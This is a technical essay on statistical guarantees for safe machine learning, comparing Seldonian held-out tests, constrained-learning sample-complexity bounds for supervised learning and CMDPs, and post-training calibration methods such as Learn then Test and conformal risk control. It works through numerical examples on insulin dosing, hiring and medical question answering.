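The guarantee holds however the algorithm found θ_c, as long as the search never used D₂. The model may be a large neural network, the objective may be non-convex, and the search may have stopped early. Even a Lagrangian method could select the candidate. If the search used D₂, the third line would fail, because the optimiser could pick a model that happened to look safe on the test data. According to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the website of a software package for these methods, later work has produced machine-checked proofs of such guarantees.

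The proof does not guarantee that the algorithm will return a model. Whether it does depends on the amount of data, how far below the limit the candidate lies, and how tight the bound is.

### A test with 1,000 samples

Suppose each outcome is scored 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.10, and δ is 0.05. The candidate causes harm in 80 of the 1,000 held-out cases, so its sample mean is 0.08. It passes the test only if the upper bound does not exceed 0.10.

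*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a bound that holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. With m independent samples, the margin is

√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) = √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

The upper bound is 0.119, and the candidate fails.

A bound from *Student's t-test* uses the spread of the observed costs. The standard deviation here is √(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.271, and the margin is

1.646 × 0.271 / √1,000 ≈ 0.014

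The upper bound is 0.094, and the same candidate passes on the same data.

| | Hoeffding | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at a sample rate of 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Upper bound | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| Result with a limit of 0.10 | NSF | Model returned |
| Most harmful cases allowed in 1,000 | 61 | 85 |

Hoeffding's margin is larger mainly because the inequality has to allow for the largest possible spread, which occurs when half of all outcomes are harmful. With that spread, a t-based margin would be 0.026. Hoeffding's margin is another 0.013 wider because its bound holds exactly for every distribution and every sample size.

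Turning the formula around gives the amount of data needed. If the candidate's cost lies a distance s below the limit, Hoeffding's margin shrinks to s when

m = ln(1/δ) / (2s²)

The required sample size is about 600 for a slack of 0.05 and about 15,000 for a slack of 0.01, compared with about 2,200 for the t-test at a slack of 0.01. At these sample sizes the candidate has only about an even chance of passing, because its cost on the held-out data is as likely to be above the true value as below it. Halving the slack quadruples the required sample size, while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it by only about half.

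The t-test gets its smaller margin by assuming that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. In this example, a model with a true harm rate just above 10% would pass about 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% the user allowed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. They argue that such algorithms are often the practical choice, since medical researchers routinely rely on the same tests. In their simulated hiring example, a regression algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not, compared with about 10,000 for the t-test version.

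They also ask designers to state such assumptions openly. They object to calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian on the assumption that the data are normally distributed, when real data will not be. The normal approximation can be much worse than in this example if rare outcomes have very large costs.

When costs are either 0 or 1, an exact binomial test would allow about 84 harmful cases in 1,000, almost as many as the t-test, without assuming normality. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when costs can take many values and their distribution is unknown.

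### Testing a policy on another policy's records

The calculation above assumes that the held-out outcomes came from the candidate itself. This is easy to arrange for a classifier, because the algorithm can apply any model to the stored cases and compare its predictions with the true labels. It is harder for a policy, because the records show what happened after the old policy's actions, and the new policy would have acted differently. Trying the new policy would expose patients or customers to the harm that the test is supposed to prevent.

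*High Confidence Policy Improvement* solves this problem with *importance sampling*, which reweights old records so that they stand in for new ones. A record, or trajectory, lists the states, actions and rewards of one episode. Its weight is

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy, π_b is the old one, and the product runs over all steps. Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often count for more, and the others count for less. If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, the average of w times the total reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward. The same holds for cost.

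The algorithm then treats the weighted rewards as ordinary samples and runs the safety test on them. In the 2015 version, the user chose a minimum level of performance, typically that of the old policy, and the algorithm returned a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its expected reward reached that level. The 2019 framework extended the test to other definitions of unwanted behaviour. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds the same kind of check to a CMDP method, using importance sampling and a one-sided t-test before each new policy goes into use.

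Computing the weights doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities, because they are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) counts this as an advantage over its own model-based approach, but notes that importance-sampling estimates have high variance.

The variance comes from the product. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or by 0.2. After 20 steps, a trajectory with ten of each action has a weight of about 0.00004. One with the first action at every step has a weight of about 127,000, but occurs only once in about a million trajectories. The average weight is 1 at every horizon, but the variance is 1.64ᵀ − 1 after T steps. Even if every trajectory had a reward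 of exactly 1, estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.01 would take:

| Steps | Variance of the weight | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| 10 | about 140 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | about 19,800 | 198 million |

Hoeffding's inequality does even worse, because its margin grows with the largest possible value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested it on 100,000 trajectories of a simulated car that must climb a hill. Episodes had 20 steps, and a single step could multiply the weight by almost 3, so a weighted reward could exceed a billion. The largest in the data was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound on the new policy's performance was −5,831,000, although performance could not be below zero.

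To fix this, they capped the weighted rewards, in this case at around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. This raised the bound to 0.154. They chose the cap using a separate twentieth of the data, for the same reason that the candidate may not use D₂. Capping costs would make a policy look safer than it is, so the user can instead treat 1 − C as a reward and find a lower bound on that.

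Capping makes the test usable, but it still needs a lot of data. In a simulation of a company's website with 20 decisions per user, it took about two million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that a policy with 12% more clicks was better than the old one. This was feasible because the site received hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a single patient with diabetes produces only one trajectory a day.

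The insulin experiment avoided the problem by changing what the algorithm searches over. A standard bolus calculator has two personal settings, which determine how much insulin to take per gram of carbohydrate and how strongly to correct high blood sugar. Each day the simulation drew both settings at random from a rectangle of plausible values and kept them for the whole day. The algorithm then looked for a smaller rectangle that would work better. Because this draw is the only random choice, the weight is a single ratio, however many meals the day contains. With uniform draws, the estimate Thomas and colleagues use is the average over past days whose settings fell inside the smaller rectangle.

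This works when there are only a few alternatives to compare. The insulin algorithm has few enough to test them all with stricter individual bounds instead of splitting its data. The approach would not help with a neural network that makes thousands of decisions in a row. Seldonian ML also lists later algorithms that replace importance sampling with a model of the environment, which reduces the variance but makes the result depend on the model.

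### Can a user choose a penalty?

The main argument for the framework is that experts in other fields can state their safety requirements without knowing machine learning. A doctor can say how often low blood sugar is acceptable and how sure she wants to be, but not how many units of reward to subtract for each episode, because the right number depends on the patient, the data and the algorithm.

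Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simulated employer who predicts job applicants' aptitude from a numerical score for their résumés. There are two groups of equal size, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé score. On average, this underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount, a gap of 0.67 between the two errors. More data would not help, because the most accurate prediction itself produces the gap.

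The employer wants a gap of at most 0.1. It could subtract λ times the gap from the objective and look for the right λ. Averaged over 1,000 simulated training sets, the smallest value that worked was about 4.9. The employer could not have worked out that value from the 0.1 limit, and finding it took far more data than a real employer would have.

The figure is hard to reproduce. With unlimited data, the printed formula, which penalises the absolute gap, requires a λ of only 0.85. Penalising the squared gap would require about 4.25, so the simulation may have used a different penalty from the one in the text. Still, this supports the wider point that the right weight depends on technical details that mean nothing to the user.

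However, the comparison with 4.9 is mainly an argument against fixed penalties, which many researchers in constrained learning also reject. It is a weaker argument against Lagrangian methods in general, because dual ascent also starts from the limit. The employer would enter 0.1 and the algorithm would find λ. Thomas and colleagues write that an algorithm should ideally set λ from the data, and that if it also used finite-sample bounds, it would be the type of algorithm they propose.

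The finite-sample error remains. With 1,000 applicants, dual ascent would find a prediction rule whose gap is 0.1 for those applicants. For a fixed rule, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true gap could easily be 0.15. A safety test would reject the rule, because even a measured gap well below 0.1 would leave too much doubt. The two families differ mainly in how they handle this error, rather than in who chooses λ.

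A test also limits the damage from a badly chosen penalty. Thomas and colleagues combine the two in a version of their regression algorithm that adds a penalty during candidate selection. If the penalty weight λ is too small, the usual penalty method returns a model that discriminates too much. The combined algorithm still accounts for the limit on discrimination when it selects a candidate, and if the candidate is unacceptable anyway, it will probably return NSF.

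Seldonian algorithms leave some technical choices to the designer, such as how to split the data and which bound to use, and Hoeffding's inequality requires a maximum possible cost. Users can specify constraints through Seldonian ML's graphical interface, but the toolkit can't train some common types of model, such as random forests. The user still has to define the harm. An algorithm that limits time spent with low blood sugar gives no assurance about high blood sugar, and the framework does not address harms that nobody thought of.

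### What "no solution found" leaves in place

The first line of the proof treats NSF as acceptable by definition. Without this rule, there might be no Seldonian algorithm, since a small data set may not support any model. But when an algorithm returns NSF, something else has to choose the dose or make the hiring decision, and the guarantee is only as good as that fallback.

In the insulin case, the fallback is sound. If the algorithm returns NSF, the patient keeps the old rule, which meets the constraint exactly because the limit is that rule's average cost.

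When the limit is fixed, however, the test can leave a more harmful rule in place. Suppose a hospital's current rule harms 15% of patients and the limit is 10%. A candidate rule has a true harm rate of 9% and shows the same rate in 1,000 held-out cases. The t-test allows an observed rate of at most 8.5%, so the candidate fails and the hospital keeps its current rule. The algorithm has worked as designed, but patients would have been better off with the candidate. A Lagrangian method would probably have produced a rule close to it.

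Sometimes there is no fallback, as when a university has to rank this year's applicants and can't wait for more data. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when an algorithm must return something other than "No Solution Found" (NSF). They reject dropping the constraint and using ordinary regression, and suggest looking for weaker guarantees instead. For example, an algorithm might return only models that nobody could show to be unacceptable using the data it had. That would protect the developer from a charge of negligence, but give applicants much less assurance than the original constraint.

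Because NSF counts as safe, the 5% limits the share of all runs that end with an unacceptable model, which can be much smaller than the share of released models that are unacceptable. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each train and test a model. At 900 of them the candidate is just over the safety limit, and 45 of these (5%) pass by luck. At the other 100 the candidate is acceptable, and 60 pass. The failure rate is 4.5%, within the 5% limit, but 45 of the 105 models in use, or 43%, are unacceptable. The example is extreme, because candidates far above the safety limit would almost never pass, and candidate selection is supposed to avoid those just above it. But a user who receives a model can't conclude that it has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

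NSF also comes without an explanation. There may be too little data, the search may have missed a good model, or the request may be impossible. In the hiring example, suppose the employer wants both the average prediction and the average error to be nearly equal across the two groups. If the rule multiplies the résumé score by a number k between 0 and 1, the gap in predictions is 2k and the gap in errors is 2(1 − k). The gaps always add up to 2, so they can't both be small. More data wouldn't fix this, though it would help if too little data were the cause. Thomas and colleagues list explaining an NSF result as an open problem.

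Most users who get NSF will collect more data and try again, and each attempt is another chance for an unacceptable model to pass. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes an algorithm that tests a new policy after each batch of data, and it originally gave 2δ as the upper bound on the probability of at least one error in k rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the risk over ten attempts could therefore be up to 50%. A user who plans ten attempts can keep the total risk at 5% by setting δ to 0.005 for each, which raises the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires by about 77%. If the number of attempts is open-ended, the test needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, however often the user checks them.

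## The case that constrained learning can carry its own guarantee

A held-out test works for any model, but it takes data away from training and may return no model. Several research groups argue that constrained learning can do without it. They prove bounds on how far a trained model can exceed the limit on new data, given the size of the training set and the range of models the learner could have chosen.

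### Paying for the search

The training data normally can't serve as the test because of the selection effect: an optimiser favours models that happen to look safe on the data it sees. A wider margin can make up for this. If the learner chooses among k models that were fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin for n samples becomes

√(ln(k/δ) / (2n))

and holds for all k models at once. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one model, 5.5 for 20 models and 9.2 for a million. Under a limit of 10%, a model chosen from 20 may therefore cause harm in at most 45 of the 1,000 training cases, and a model chosen from a million in at most 8.

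Counting models no longer works when they have continuous parameters, because there are infinitely many. Learning theory instead uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Linear rules with nine inputs have a VC dimension of 10.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, build a theory of constrained learning on this idea. Let P* be the smallest expected loss of any model in the class that stays within the limit. The class is *PACC learnable* if, for every ε and δ and every data distribution, some number of samples is enough to find a model that with probability at least 1 − δ has

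expected loss ≤ P* + ε and g(a(D)) ≤ ε

The definition also covers limits that apply to each case separately, which the model must respect in all but a fraction ε of cases.

Unlike the Seldonian condition, this result guarantees good performance as well as safety, and it allows the constraint to be violated by up to ε. A user who wants no violation can train against the limit d − ε, but the performance guarantee is then relative to the best model under that tighter limit.

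Chamon and Ribeiro's first theorem states that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is learnable without constraints, and that the sample size has the same form in both cases:

N = C · (d_VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d_VC is the VC dimension and C is an unspecified constant. As with Hoeffding's inequality, halving ε quadruples the number of samples required. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 1.6 to the bracket, which hardly matters if d_VC is in the thousands.

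The theorem's further claim, that minimising the loss on the sample subject to the limit on the sample will find such a model, is too strong as printed. Suppose the class has only two models. One predicts perfectly and has a harm rate exactly at the limit of 10%. The other never causes harm but always predicts wrongly. However large the sample, the accurate model's measured harm rate is above 10% about half the time, and training then returns the useless model. Loosening the training limit by ε/2 fixes this and still keeps the true violation below ε. The flaw affects only the performance guarantee, since the useless model is safe.

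### From the exact optimum to a Lagrangian method

Nobody can compute the exact constrained optimum for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro's second theorem therefore concerns the dual problem, in which a multiplier prices the constraint. They show that its solution is *near-PACC*: the violation still shrinks to zero with more data, but the loss may stay above P* by a fixed amount. With one constraint, that amount is

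ε₀ = (1 + λ) M ν

where ν measures how closely the network can imitate any function in a larger, ideal class, M is the fastest rate at which the losses change with the model's output, and λ is the right multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and λ = 2, the amount is 0.03. With λ = 50 it is 0.51, which would be useless for a loss between 0 and 1. A demanding constraint has a large multiplier and so needs a richer network, which in turn has a higher VC dimension and needs more data. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that λ is hard to evaluate and that standard estimates of it are often too loose to be informative.

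The second theorem also needs stronger assumptions. The losses must be convex in the model's output, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when harm occurs. A user who wants to limit a harm rate has to use a smoother cost instead, and the guarantee then applies to that cost.

Their algorithm has its own convergence theorem, which assumes that the learner trains the network almost to the optimum for every value of the multiplier. In their experiments they instead updated the multiplier after each pass through the data, and they note that the theorem no longer applies. The results were still good, though the evidence for this comes from held-out data rather than from the bound. On census-type income data, reversing each person's gender changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's test predictions and less than 1% of the constrained network's.

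### What newer theorems change

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) replaces the ordinary Lagrangian with the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. This removes ε₀, so with enough data the loss can come arbitrarily close to P*. The bound on the violation is the largest gap between sample cost and true cost over all models in the class. For one constraint, the bound holds with probability 1 − 3δ, so 95% confidence requires a δ of about 0.017.

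The augmented Lagrangian method also produces a single model. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, switching a defendant's recorded gender changed 7.6% of the predictions of the last model trained with the ordinary Lagrangian, and 1.5% with the augmented one. Drawing at random from the ordinary method's past models did about as well, but requires storing them all.

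In return, Boero and colleagues assume that the losses and the network are twice differentiable, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. They also make assumptions about the shape of the problem near its optimum, which a user can't check in advance. Finally, they assume that sample costs are close to true costs for every model in the class, rather than deriving it, which is the difficult part for a large network.

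Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) drop the convexity assumption in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. Their losses can have almost any bounded shape without jumps, so a steep ramp can approximate a 0-or-1 harm. They study kernel methods, which build a model from similarity functions centred on the data points, and allow more complex models as the sample grows. Under some further conditions, the error in the estimated optimal loss falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

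Safety is harder to guarantee in this setting. At the right multiplier, several models may be equally good, and the dual problem then determines only an average of their costs. In the two-action example, a multiplier of 2 produced a tie between a policy with no cost and one with four times the permitted cost. Rahimi and colleagues define the *closure-realization gap*, which bounds the violation that can remain however much training data is used. The gap is zero if no such tie arises, for instance when each input has a unique best output. They also construct a problem in which the gap is 0.25 and the learner may return a model that exceeds the limit by that much, even with unlimited data.

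They prove that for such rich classes no single sample size is enough for every data distribution. Each distribution has a sufficient size, but it depends on facts the user doesn't know, and the theorem gives no formula for the safety part. They argue that earlier guarantees of this kind also depend on the distribution, because those guarantees assume that some model meets the limits with room to spare, and the amount of room varies from problem to problem. By contrast, a user can calculate the margin of a Hoeffding test before collecting any data.

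### Relaxed and strict feasibility in CMDPs

For sequential problems, the corresponding theorems count how many samples a learner needs to find a good policy in an unknown CMDP. They distinguish two goals, and both must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Relaxed feasibility:** the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best acceptable policy's, and its expected cost is at most d + ε.
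- **Strict feasibility:** the reward is again within ε of the best, and the expected cost is at most d.

Even strict feasibility leaves a probability δ of returning an unacceptable policy. Strict feasibility matches the Seldonian condition for expected cost and adds a performance guarantee.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, show how to reach both goals with a simulator that can start from any state:

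1. Sample the next state many times for every combination of state and action, and use the results to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Replace the limit d with a new limit. For strict feasibility it is d − Δ, and for relaxed feasibility it is slightly above d.
3. Run dual ascent on the estimated model, finding the best policy for each value of the multiplier.
4. Return a random mixture of all the policies from step 3.

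The tightened limit provides a safety margin. If the estimated cost of the returned policy is at most d − Δ and the estimation error is at most Δ, the true cost is at most d. In the full proof, Δ also covers the small error that remains when dual ascent stops.

The harder question is how large Δ can be without losing too much reward. Suppose every step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the safest policy's expected cost is ζ below the limit. Take the best acceptable policy and use the safest one instead in a share Δ/ζ of episodes. The expected cost falls by at least Δ if it was at the limit, and the reward falls by at most HΔ/ζ, because no episode can earn more than H. To keep this loss below ε/2, Δ can be at most

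Δ = ζε / (2H)

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this value, which also explains why strict feasibility needs more data. The learner has to estimate costs to within about ζε/H instead of ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so strict feasibility takes about (H/ζ)² times as many.

### The rates for online learning

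Liu and colleagues study the more realistic case in which the agent has no such simulator and must learn by running episodes from start to finish. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is

relaxed: SAH³ / ε² strict: SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The ratio is H²/ζ². With H = 10 it is 100 for ζ = 1 and 10,000 for ζ = 0.1. The table uses ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible reward over ten steps.

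| | Relaxed | Strict, ζ = 1 | Strict, ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the training limit | +0.05 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Episodes, 20 states and 4 actions | 8 million | 800 million | 80 billion |
| Episodes, 1,000 states and 10 actions | 1 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |

Actual requirements would be higher because the omitted constants are not small. For example, the algorithm adds a bonus for exploring rarely visited states, and the bonus's two terms have factors of about 51 and 60.

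The relaxed rate matches the known lower bound for learning without a constraint. So if a violation of ε is acceptable, a cost limit adds almost nothing to the data required in the worst case. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case, even with a simulator. In their hardest problems, a small error in the estimated cost makes the best policy appear to violate the limit, so the learner must choose one with much lower reward.

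The factor has the same origin in problems that run indefinitely. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) measure reward and cost per step and find that strict feasibility takes 1/ζ² times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. The two results agree. For example, a margin of 1 over ten steps is 0.1 per step, and both results give a ratio of 100.

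Additional constraints widen the difference between relaxed and strict feasibility. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives bounds on the number of samples that grow in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. Ten constraints would multiply the relaxed bound by 10 and the strict bound by 1,000. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so a better algorithm might need fewer samples.

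Most of the extra data in the strict case is needed for performance. A user who cares only about safety can run the relaxed algorithm with the limit d − ε. This keeps the expected cost at or below d with the relaxed algorithm's data requirement, but may lower the reward by up to Hε/ζ + ε. With H = 10, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is a loss of 1.1 out of a possible 10. If ζ is 0.1 instead, this method fails because no policy has an expected cost below the tightened limit.

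Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes ζ as an input, and Wei and colleagues require a lower bound on it. Users rarely know ζ, but they can estimate it with a simulator, and Vaswani and colleagues show how to do this to within a factor of two. In their discounted setting, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. If it is 10 and ε = 0.1, estimating ζ takes about one ten-thousandth of the samples that strict learning needs, again ignoring constants.

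### A guarantee for a mixture

The four CMDP results above apply to a *mixture policy*, which draws one of the policies from training at random and follows it. Liu and colleagues prove their bound by adding up signed violations, which lets errors cancel as described earlier. As *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out, the constraint then holds only on average over the random draw, and the deployed policy may violate it.

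Whether this matters depends on how often the user draws. In the two-action example, an agent that draws a new policy from the cycle for each episode meets the limit, because only one of the four policies takes the risk. But if 1,000 clinics each drew one policy and kept it, about 250 of them would run a policy with four times the permitted cost. The average over all clinics would be at the limit, but the failure rate by the Seldonian definition would be 25%.

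Mixtures can also be very large. In Liu and colleagues' relaxed setting, the number of multiplier updates per episode is of order H⁴/ε⁴, or 100 million for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. Each update produces a policy, though many would be repeats. In a small problem, the user can merge the policies into one randomised policy by averaging their tables of visit frequencies, but neural networks can't be merged this way. Methods with last-iterate guarantees settle on a single policy, so the user doesn't have to store a mixture or draw a policy from it at random.

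### A usable number for a large network

None of these theorems gives a useful bound for a large neural network. The CMDP rates grow with the number of states, and a robot with 20 sensors, each rounded to ten values, has 10²⁰ states.

For supervised learning, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, print the sampling error with its constants. For losses between 0 and 1 it is

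2 √( (1 + ln(4 (2N)^d_VC / δ)) / N )

The formula bounds the error in the estimated optimum, and bounds on a model's cost have the same general form. A network with a million weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more. At a dimension of a million, with a million training samples, the formula gives an error bound of 7.6 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The next table shows how many samples would reduce the bound to 0.01 at 95% confidence.

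| Method | What the bound covers | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data | One trained model of any size | 15,000 |
| VC formula, dimension 10 | All linear rules with nine inputs | 6.8 million |
| VC formula, dimension 1 million | All settings of a large network | 1.1 trillion |

A sharper analysis would reduce the number of samples needed, but not by enough. Even if the constant C in Chamon and Ribeiro's sample-size formula were 1, the large network would still need 10 billion samples.

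The bounds are large because they cover every model in the class and every possible data distribution. Real networks usually do much better than the bounds, as the income experiment suggests. But a developer can only find out how well a particular network does by testing it on new data.

Defenders of the approach may reply that a bound can be useful without certifying a particular network. The lower bounds apply to every algorithm that guarantees both strict feasibility and near-optimal reward, including one that ends with a held-out test. When the margin ζ is small, such an algorithm must use a lot of data, give up reward or sometimes return nothing. Doubling ζ cuts the strict bound to a quarter, so a developer who knows this can try to widen the margin, for example by adding a safer fallback action, before collecting more data.

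The theorems also give a rule for tightening the limit: the margin Δ should be about as large as the estimation error, so it can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Tightening reduces reward by roughly λΔ, where λ is the multiplier that training already finds. For a large network, the developer has to estimate the error from data instead of taking it from the bound. Candidate selection in a Seldonian algorithm does this when it predicts the margin of the upcoming test.

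## The case for calibrating an already trained model

A Seldonian algorithm trains one candidate and then accepts or rejects it. But training often leaves choices open, such as how confident a language model must be before it answers, or which of several saved versions to deploy. Calibration uses fresh data to make these choices. The developer trains a model by any method, including a Lagrangian one, freezes it, and looks for a setting whose cost provably stays within the limit.

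Developers already tune such settings on validation data, usually by picking whichever scores best. Farzaneh and Simeone (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026) call this "best-effort" tuning, because the chosen setting may have scored best by chance. They take a list of settings from any tuning method and ask what they can prove about the chosen one from finite data.

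### Learn then Test

Their monograph centres on a framework from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the settings θ₁, …, θ_N before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that it is unacceptable, g(θⱼ) > 0.
2. Measure each setting's cost on the calibration data and compute a p-value. If the setting is unacceptable, its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, and likewise for every other level.
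3. Correct for the number of tests, so that the probability of passing even one unacceptable setting is at most δ.
4. Deploy any setting that passes. If none does, return nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is acceptable, so the developer can pick the best performer among them, even by comparing them on the same data.

Suppose a language model answers medical questions only when its confidence reaches a threshold. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a correct answer or a refusal has a loss of 0. Wrong answers are limited to 10% of all questions, and δ is 0.05. The developer tries six thresholds on 1,000 questions. Each threshold's p-value is the chance of seeing as few wrong answers as it produced, or fewer, if its true rate were exactly 10%.

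| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 40 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 62 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 64% | 76 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 79 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 83 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 79% | 97 | 0.40 |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of tests. Each p-value must be at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the lowest threshold that passes is 0.7. Each unacceptable setting passes with probability at most δ/6, and there are at most six of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ.

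*Holm's procedure* compares the smallest p-value with δ/6, the next with δ/5, and so on until one fails. It has the same guarantee and also passes 0.6, because 0.013 is below 0.05/3.

*Fixed-sequence testing* does better still here. The developer fixes an order in advance, in this case from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each threshold at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Every threshold down to 0.5 passes, so the model can answer 73% of questions instead of 64%. The developer doesn't need to divide δ among the tests, because an unacceptable threshold can pass only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most 5%.

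### Twenty models at the limit

Saved versions from a training run that swings around the limit have no natural order from safe to risky. Suppose there are 20 and each has a true cost exactly at the limit, or a hair above it. If the developer tests each one independently at 5%, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A Bonferroni correction runs each test at 0.25%, which keeps the total just below 5% but makes the tests harder to pass. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's margin widens from 0.039 to 0.055, the same as for a learner that chooses among 20 models. The exact binomial test is less demanding, but the number of harmful cases it allows still falls from 84 to 73.

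If all 20 models are tested on the same 1,000 cases, their results are correlated and the uncorrected risk is below 64%. Nearly identical models would pass or fail together, so the risk would stay close to 5%. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary.

In the previous section, the margin had to cover every model that training might have returned. Here it has to cover only the settings on the list, because the calibration data wasn't used in training. A network with a million weights therefore needs no more calibration data than a linear rule.

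### A guarantee that averages over calibration sets

A related method is less strict. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

(total cost on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ d

where B is the largest possible cost of one case. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 10%, this allows 99 wrong answers, so the model in the table could use a threshold of 0.4. The proof relies on symmetry. The next question is equally likely to be any one of the 1,001, and the rule assumes the worst about the one it has not seen.

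The expected cost of the next case is therefore at most d, but this expectation averages over calibration sets as well as over cases. A procedure that harmed everyone after one calibration set in ten, and nobody after the other nine, would satisfy a limit of 10%.

Real failures are milder but frequent. In one experiment, the method set the threshold for a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over the limit. Some of the spread is noise from the 781 test images, but without it more than 40% would still be over. By the Seldonian definition, this failure rate is nearly as high as that of a model that meets the limit only on its training sample.

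An average guarantee may be enough for a company that recalibrates every week, because good and bad weeks can cancel out. It is less useful to a hospital that calibrates only once, since no later calibration can offset a bad one.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of all questions answered wrongly meets this condition, but the share of given answers that are wrong does not, because a stricter threshold can remove correct answers. Without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that the choice of setting must not depend much on any single calibration case. Learn then Test requires neither monotonicity nor stability.

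*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee on medical answers, removing low-confidence claims to limit the share of false claims among those left. The limit had to hold in at least 80% of 1,000 random splits. A version of conformal risk control adapted to this kind of error fell short of that rate. Learn then Test reached it but was much more conservative. The paper's own method, which simulates the largest estimation error across all settings and uses it as the margin, reached the rate while being less conservative, although its guarantee holds only asymptotically.

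### Retraining until the model passes

If a model fails and the developer retrains it and tests it again on the same 1,000 cases, the risk of error adds up over the attempts, as it does for repeated Seldonian tests. A developer who looks at the cases the model got wrong can also fit the next version to them, and the p-values are then no longer valid.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical software, where updates are frequent and good test data are scarce. The developer learns only whether each update passed, so ten updates have only 1,023 possible histories of passes and failures, which limits how far the test data can influence later versions. With 1,000 cases, a Bonferroni correction for all these histories widens Hoeffding's margin to 0.070. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier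 result was a failure, so correcting for ten tests is enough and the margin is 0.051. The method also gains power by reassigning a successful test's share of δ to later tests.

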